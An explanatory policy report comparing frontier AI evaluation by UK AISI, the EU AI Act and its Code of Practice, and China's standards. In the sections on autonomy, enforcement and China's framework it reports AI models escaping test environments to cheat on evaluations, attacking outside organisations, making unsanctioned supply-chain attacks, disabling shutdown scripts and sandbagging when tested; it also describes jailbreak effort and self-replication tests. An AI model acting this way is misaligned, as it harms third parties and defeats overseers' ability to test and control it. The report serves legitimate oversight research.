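AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three initial changes. The institute tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designs tests and test environments. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, helped with the work, which was still unfinished in October.

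During the pause, part of cyber offence went untested because the tests themselves had become dangerous, although it was still a top priority for ministers, the institute had money and experts for it, and models were improving quickly. UK AISI's list of publications includes no new cyber capability scores between the incident report and late October.

The new controls may also make some results less realistic. The institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. If testers now restrict that access, a model's score may understate what an attacker could do with it. Avoiding harm to outsiders justifies this loss of realism, but scores from before and after the pause may not be directly comparable.

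### Zero Energy

Two months after testing resumed, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path planted for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted path, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

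The models started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. The testers gave them the goal of taking administrative control of the research part of the company, and no other guidance (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

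The models also formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

There are several reasons not to read this as proof that the models could break into any well-run company:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not describe what ordinary users can do.
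- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
- The testers had turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- The company had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual today.

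The router mistake matters most because it removed a stage of the attack that the designers had meant to include. On the other hand, a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human helper could have improved the results. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

In response to the result, UK AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to class both models as "Critical", the company's own threshold for cyber capability, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. The result also meant that the institute's hardest test stopped being useful early. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

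### Chemistry and biology

Besides its question sets and its study of non-experts, UK AISI has models write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute then had some of them tested in a laboratory to check whether a good score meant the protocol would work.

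Other questions cover troubleshooting, which matters because a beginner with good instructions can still get stuck. Human experts scored 44% on the written questions, and by late 2025 the best models scored a little over 80%. A harder version adds a photograph, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish. Models first beat the experts on this version in mid-2025. UK AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

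Agents did less well at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes. They could find the right sequences in online databases even when the instructions did not name them, but struggled to join them in the correct order.

UK AISI's publication list up to late October 2026 includes no newer scores of this kind for general-purpose models, though the institute may well have some that it keeps secret. Its two biology publications that month were about specialised tools. One tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals would be less useful. The other found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. UK AISI's trends report does not list radiological or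 nuclear weapons among the fields it tests.

### Autonomy and loss of control

UK AISI tests whether models can work for long periods without help, partly because a model would need this skill to escape human control. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 the best models completed more than 40%. The institute also gives models simplified AI research tasks to track whether they could speed up the development of their successors.

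It tests self-replication with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. The published rise from 5% to 60% covers 11 of them, across four stages: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping it there. Typical tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying time on a cloud service. Models did better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at the later ones.

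A model that succeeds on 60% of separate tasks may succeed less often in practice, where it would have to complete several stages. For example, if it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). It would also have to avoid detection. UK AISI considers success outside a test unlikely for the models it studied.

Another danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. This would undermine every other result in the suite. UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when told to. It then used an automatic monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests, and found no model that reasoned about underperforming without being told to. But in a few cases, models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The search could also have missed a model that left its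 intention to underperform out of its written reasoning.

Since late 2025 the institute has put more work into propensity, meaning how models tend to behave. In April 2026 it described tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. That September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on.

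### Safeguards

UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. In tests on biological misuse, they jailbroke the first of two models in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and a new attack, a fortyfold difference in effort.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects, so this figure is weak evidence about the others. Testers often found it much easier to get help with other malicious requests, even from the same model. More capable models were not reliably safer. In one comparison of models, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

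The hours experts need to jailbreak a system may soon become a poor measure of its safeguards. In February 2026 the institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool would need much less skill or patience than the experts in the earlier tests.

### Persuasion and social effects

The institute's best-known work on influence is a set of large experiments on political persuasion, which *Science* published on 4 December 2025. Participants discussed a political issue with a model, and the researchers measured how their attitudes changed compared with those of a control group. The researchers varied the model's size, its training and its instructions on how to argue.

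To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-source models of different sizes the same final training, and found that larger models persuaded people more. But training a model specifically to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger, and allowed small open-source models to rival much larger commercial ones. A government rule that covers only the largest models would therefore miss a small one trained for propaganda.

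In the experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to fill the conversation with facts that sounded checkable, but it also made the models less accurate. Training the models to persuade, another of the most effective methods, also reduced their accuracy.

The results measure attitude changes in people who had agreed to have a conversation. Outside a study, someone can ignore a chatbot or hear the other side. A second UK AISI project studied more ordinary use. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In randomised trials, chatbots and internet searches increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost the same amount. The institute notes that other studies have reached different conclusions.

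It also studies emotional dependence. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When a companion chatbot service went down, hourly posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual number, and many users described symptoms of withdrawal. These findings describe people's behaviour and don't include a score that a regulator could use to compare models.

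### Access and the October 2026 statement

UK AISI has voluntary partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that AISI has no legal power to make them share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Companies interrupted AISI's access for 17 days in autumn 2026 at the White House's request.

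Even when UK AISI gets access to a model before release, there may be little time to act on a result. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model within days, and the results became public on 1 December. The institute can warn a company or a minister before a release, but it cannot delay the release.

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI set out a wider role for itself in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In a speech to the United Nations that September, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable models. UK AISI argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development, so a test shortly before release comes too late for them.

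UK AISI therefore wants to work with developers and other governments on technical practices and controls that could later become formal standards. It offers its experience from three years of testing, but says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". This approach protects the goodwill its access depends on. It also means developers can decline its advice, and UK AISI has no right to check what happens inside a company during training.

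## What does the European Union require and pay for?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for danger, and since August 2026 it can fine those that don't. Its Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also put about €9 million into a tender for outside help with its own tests of these risks and of wider social harms. The tests that the EU has set out match its priorities more closely than those of the US or the UK do. But developers still do most of the testing, and the Commission has not announced any evaluation of a model under its new powers.

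### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

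Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, the size of its training data or its number of registered users.

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act doesn't list the tests to run or set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

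### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns Article 55 into ten commitments on safety and security. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta had not signed by May 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and can expect more requests for information.

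Signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and assess the model again. They also run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance.

For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The EU therefore requires thresholds, which the US and UK institutes mostly lack, but it lets each company set its own, so two companies could comply with different thresholds.

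The company sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. The Office may therefore first see the results on the day of release, whereas UK AISI has often tested models itself before then. The company publishes a summary only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

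### The four specified risks

The Code defines the four risks that every signatory must assess as follows:

- **CBRN:** enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making such weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or use, and making their effects much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in its goals, and a model creating or improving other AI systems by itself.
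- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Here too, the definition covers both help for newcomers and greater impact from attacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** helping someone to distort, as part of a strategy, what people believe or do. The targets may be large groups of people or the few who make high-stakes decisions, and the means include persuasion, deception and messages tailored to each person.

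The definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence each include two threat models, one for novices and one for skilled groups. A developer that studied only novices would leave half of each definition uncovered.

Assessing loss-of-control risk requires testing both a model's capabilities, such as self-replication, and its propensities, such as resisting changes to its goals. The Code calls for both, which goes further than CAISI's mandate in the US.

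### The wider list

Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start from the broad types of harm in the Act and draw on a list of examples, including major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power, images of child sexual abuse, and risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, and democratic processes.

A risk from this list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The first condition could exclude many risks. For example, if a small, old model can already produce abusive images, a company can argue that the danger does not come from high-impact capabilities. The Code already classifies the four specified risks as systemic.

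The mandatory list in the Code's second draft, from December 2024, also included large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks for companies to consider. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, and other legislators objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the drafting process because the Code did not do enough to protect reliable information.

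The final version of the Code only partly addresses these objections. Companies must work through the wider list and describe to the AI Office how they did so, but each company decides for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk of its model. If a company decides it is not, the Code does not require the company to test for it.

### What the Code demands of an evaluation

The Code gives examples of how a company can meet its standards of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company can show internal validity, meaning that the test supports its conclusion, by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating the test under different conditions. It can show external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test, by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. It can show reproducibility by giving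 the AI Office the data and code, or by having an independent group repeat the work.

The rules on elicitation require more than most government testers can manage. The company's testers must match the efforts of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being studied. They should also give the model the tools and surrounding software it would have in normal use. The Code mentions retraining the model as one way to get its best performance, but UK AISI often cannot retrain the models it tests. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

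Samwald and colleagues also set out what the testers need:

- knowledge of the field, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work
- enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods
- enough computing power for long runs and repeats
- where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and its written reasoning.

The 20-day guideline could be hard to follow when companies release new models every few weeks or months, but they may reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

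Companies must report how they elicited the model's capabilities and scored the results. They must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could notice from these, for instance, that a company had counted a model's refusals to answer as lack of ability. Five examples are too few to show how often this happened, but the Office can ask for more.

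The demands are quite general. The Code requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" and lists question sets, red-teaming, uplift studies and simulations as possible methods, but it doesn't mandate any of them for a particular risk. This generality keeps the Code from going out of date, but makes it harder to prove that a company has done too little.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must test their own models and also have independent outside evaluators test them. The evaluators can't depend on the company financially, and the company can't control their conclusions. They also need expertise in the risk and good information security.

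A company can skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially add to the risk.

The reference model must have gone through a full assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception should matter little for the most capable new models, which usually score higher than their predecessors.

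A company can also go without outside tests if it cannot find anyone qualified. It has to search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This could happen fairly often because, according to Christoph, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and assessing some of the Code's risks requires rare expertise.

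After a release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms could make outside research much easier, but companies set the criteria for selecting evaluators.

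### How companies approach harmful manipulation

Two large signatories started from opposite positions on harmful manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its Preparedness Framework, and said it would deal with the problem through usage policies and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The framework's threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings.

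Google DeepMind's approach fits the Code better. Manipulation is one of the four specified risks, so a signatory must define measurable tiers for it, and a usage policy alone would not be enough.

Deciding what the tiers should measure is harder. Experiments like UK AISI's on political persuasion clearly measure how much people's attitudes change, but researchers have not agreed how large a change would make a model a systemic risk. The participants also knew they were in a study, while the Code is particularly concerned with people who can't tell that someone is influencing them. Testing manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, such as ministers and generals, would be harder still because few are likely to volunteer.

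### The €9 million tender

The Commission also wants tests from outside the companies. In 2025 it invited bids for *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a tender funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme, as Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Bids for the tender's six parts, or lots, were due on 25 August. The values in the table come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by an employee of a company that helps organisations bid for public contracts.

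| Lot | Subject | Reported value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.80 million | 19.8% |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.00 million | 22.0% |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80 million | 19.8% |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13.2% |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.20 million | 13.2% |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 11.9% |

These values add up to €9,080,000, the total that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave before bidding opened. A tender listing from 10 July 2025, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives a higher estimate of €9,330,000. The Commission may have raised the budget before the call. Even if all of the extra €250,000 went to one lot, no lot's share would change by more than about two and a half percentage points.

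The four specified risks receive three-quarters of the money. Loss of control gets as much as CBRN, so the Commission already treats it as a risk to test for, although the evidence about it is less settled than the evidence on cyber offence. Manipulation gets only 60% as much as cyber offence, even though its tests are less developed and usually need human participants.

The Commission's tender has a separate lot for sociotechnical risks, which are not among the four risks on the Code's mandatory list. SamuelK describes them as broad social harms such as bias, discrimination, and threats to freedom of speech or health. The Commission is therefore paying for work on discrimination after the Code's drafters removed it from the mandatory list. The British government, by contrast, has said that UK AISI will not focus on bias.

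The contractors have to do much more than write questions. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the notice for the tender, gives the first five lots a similar set of tasks:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could happen and set thresholds
- build new evaluations that only the Commission can see
- adapt existing public evaluations
- write a standard procedure and report template for risk assessments
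- carry out complex tests on request, including red-teaming and uplift studies
- brief the Office regularly on new models, methods and incidents.

The threat model and the threshold sensibly come before the test. The private evaluations are useful because developers cannot train their models on them and because public benchmarks cover some of the Code's risks poorly. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents.

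FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats and also works for the US government, and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, will help with threat models and test engineering. FAR.AI (2026) promised in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* to give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years. FAR.AI will also be a red-teaming subcontractor for the manipulation lot, but it did not name that lot's lead contractor or the winners of the other lots.

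If the reported value is right, the CBRN group has about €600,000 a year for six organisations. That could pay for good question sets and some red-teaming, but probably not for many laboratory studies with volunteers. The whole tender is worth about €3 million a year over three years, much less than CAISI's 2026 budget of around $15 million. The comparison is rough because CAISI's budget also pays for its staff, while the AI Office pays its staff separately.

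### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert about a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

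Under Article 93 the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculated that 3% would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet.

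An implementing regulation came into force on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses experts, opens cases and closes them.

A company can refuse to let UK AISI test its model, but it risks a fine if it refuses the Commission under Article 92. UK AISI routinely tests new models when companies agree, while the Commission uses Article 92 to evaluate a model in response to a specific doubt about compliance or an alert about risk. The Act does not create a programme in which the Commission tests each new model before release.

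### Staff and experts

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, gave these figures to the European Parliament before the new powers took effect (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. On either figure, the EU has fewer than half as many people for this work as UK AISI has technical staff, and they have to enforce a law as well as understand the tests.

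The research organisation Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has been hiring, and its advertisement for contract staff in the AI Office ran until 8 September (European Commission, 2026).

Outside experts cover part of the shortfall. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 people, whose work includes systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia. Members serve two years and can be reappointed.

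The panel can also prompt an evaluation. If a simple majority of its members approves an alert about a model, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model or request changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission does not have to test the model after an alert, but alerts give the experts a formal way to raise risks that a small safety unit may have missed.

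### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission prefers to talk to companies first and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. Before August it held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they will continue and may intensify. This approach is practical with so few staff, and companies may explain problems more openly in a discussion than in a legal case, but the Office has to rely heavily on what they tell it.

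On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers.

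Two incidents over the summer gave the Commission its first difficult cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, the models did this to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

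Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, new difficulties in monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

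In November the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers have questioned this. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have little control over how companies run their most dangerous tests, even though the Code commits signatories to manage risks throughout development.

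In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA have asked EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and withdrawal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results. This criticism is fair, because a company's report cannot show whether its testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability.

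In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation could lead to the first evaluation under Article 92, but the Commission could also decide the cases from documents alone.

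## What does China test?

Before a company in China can offer a generative AI service to the public, the service generally has to pass a content test with fixed pass marks. The US, the UK and the EU set no such marks. But the Chinese test covers political speech, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights, not whether a model can help build a weapon, break into a network or escape human control.

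Chinese institutions test for those dangers by choice. The most active are the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute; the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry; and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that is not part of the government.

### The mandatory content test

Rules on generative AI from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies took effect in August 2023. Providers of generative AI services that are offered to the public and could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. The rules do not apply to a company or institute that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

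In February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks in five groups. That document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
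| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex, age or health |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damage to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliable answers in specialist services | 2 | Serious errors in a medical service |

The provider, or a firm it hires, tests the model with three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The tester draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The second has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. The third has at least 500 questions it should answer, some of them about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5%. The third bank stops a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss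 politics at all.

This test measures propensity and safeguards. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens can pass if it gives acceptable answers to the questions in the bank. None of the 31 risks is specifically about CBRN weapons, cyber offence or loss of control. A question about making a bomb might come under terrorism, and some forms of manipulation under false information, but the tester would still only mark the answer as acceptable or not, without measuring how much it would help an attacker. When the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security came out in 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted that they still dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

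The pass marks are also less exact than they look. Providers can write their own questions, so two services that both score 92% may have been given tests of very different difficulty. Still, by requiring tests for unwanted content, the Chinese state has shown that it can make a test a condition of release when it cares enough about the risk.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's official list of AI risks is much broader than its mandatory test. TC260 published the first version on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China. The framework sorts risks into types and suggests technical and organisational measures against each. The first version already mentions that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain and that people could lose control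 of advanced systems.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). It gave more space to catastrophic risks, including CBRN misuse and loss of control, and added a class of secondary risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework is not binding, but thought it could preview China's next technical standards and possibly its regulations.

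TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It drew up the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version has separate sections on AI agents and on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained the change in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that since late 2025 models have gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions can now have physical effects.

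TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also treats a model's own behaviour as a source of danger. It lists models that take system permissions without authorisation, bypass protections, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. It cites industry reports that some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, others deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example matches OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach in July, although the framework names no company. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable.

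The preface also warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves and that the speed and direction of progress may exceed what people can predict or control. One of the framework's five principles is now to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times.

On cyber offence, the framework describes how AI lets unskilled people launch complex attacks, how traditional defences fall behind, and how an agent given a legitimate task can attack a system without being told to. It also lists the risk that foreign governments will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which is a national priority but not something a model evaluation could measure.

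TC260 grades risks by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These criteria suit a regulator of services, since an error matters more in a hospital than in a game, but they suit dangerous capabilities less well. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, one user is enough to cause harm, and the model may be dangerous before any company has built a service on it.

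### What the regulator said in September 2026

On 10 September, four days before the release of version 3.0 of the framework, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks. This warning makes it hard to argue that Chinese regulators have overlooked frontier risks.

A warning about a risk does not mean that anyone tests for it, however. Asked about weak points in the current system in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's technical support centre, said that compliance testing needed work. He also said that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. These all concern whether a model is secure and well protected. He did not mention testing whether a model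 could help someone build a weapon.

In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. The EU divides the work similarly, but its law can compel a company to take part, whereas Version 3.0 is only guidance. Wen expects Version 3.0 to influence companies anyway, because regulators can use it as a standard when supervising them and users may trust a company that follows it.

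China's top leaders have also started to mention loss of control. President Xi Jinping did so in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The experts weren't sure that he meant what safety researchers mean by the term, and other parts of the speech could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

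In November 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from AI and dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI. AI Safety in China suggested that the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety it had recently hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

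### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

The closest Chinese equivalent to UK AISI's trends report is the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in July 2025. It assesses leading Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, partly with testing software from UK AISI. For each area, it uses a threat model that specifies where the model would be deployed, who or what would cause the harm, and which capability would make the harm possible.

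They then placed each model in a zone. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. In the green zone, below the yellow line, a developer can release the model and monitor it as usual. In the yellow zone, the developer should add protections and limit the release. In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment. The scheme specifies what should follow from a bad result, which many government testers do not, but the laboratory has no power to make a developer comply.

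No model crossed a red line in 2025. Version 1.5 of the report, from February 2026, updated five of the seven areas.

| Area | Result in July 2025 | New in version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | More complex attacks |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Models that try to persuade other models |
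| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of harmful training data on honesty |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that change their own memory and tools |
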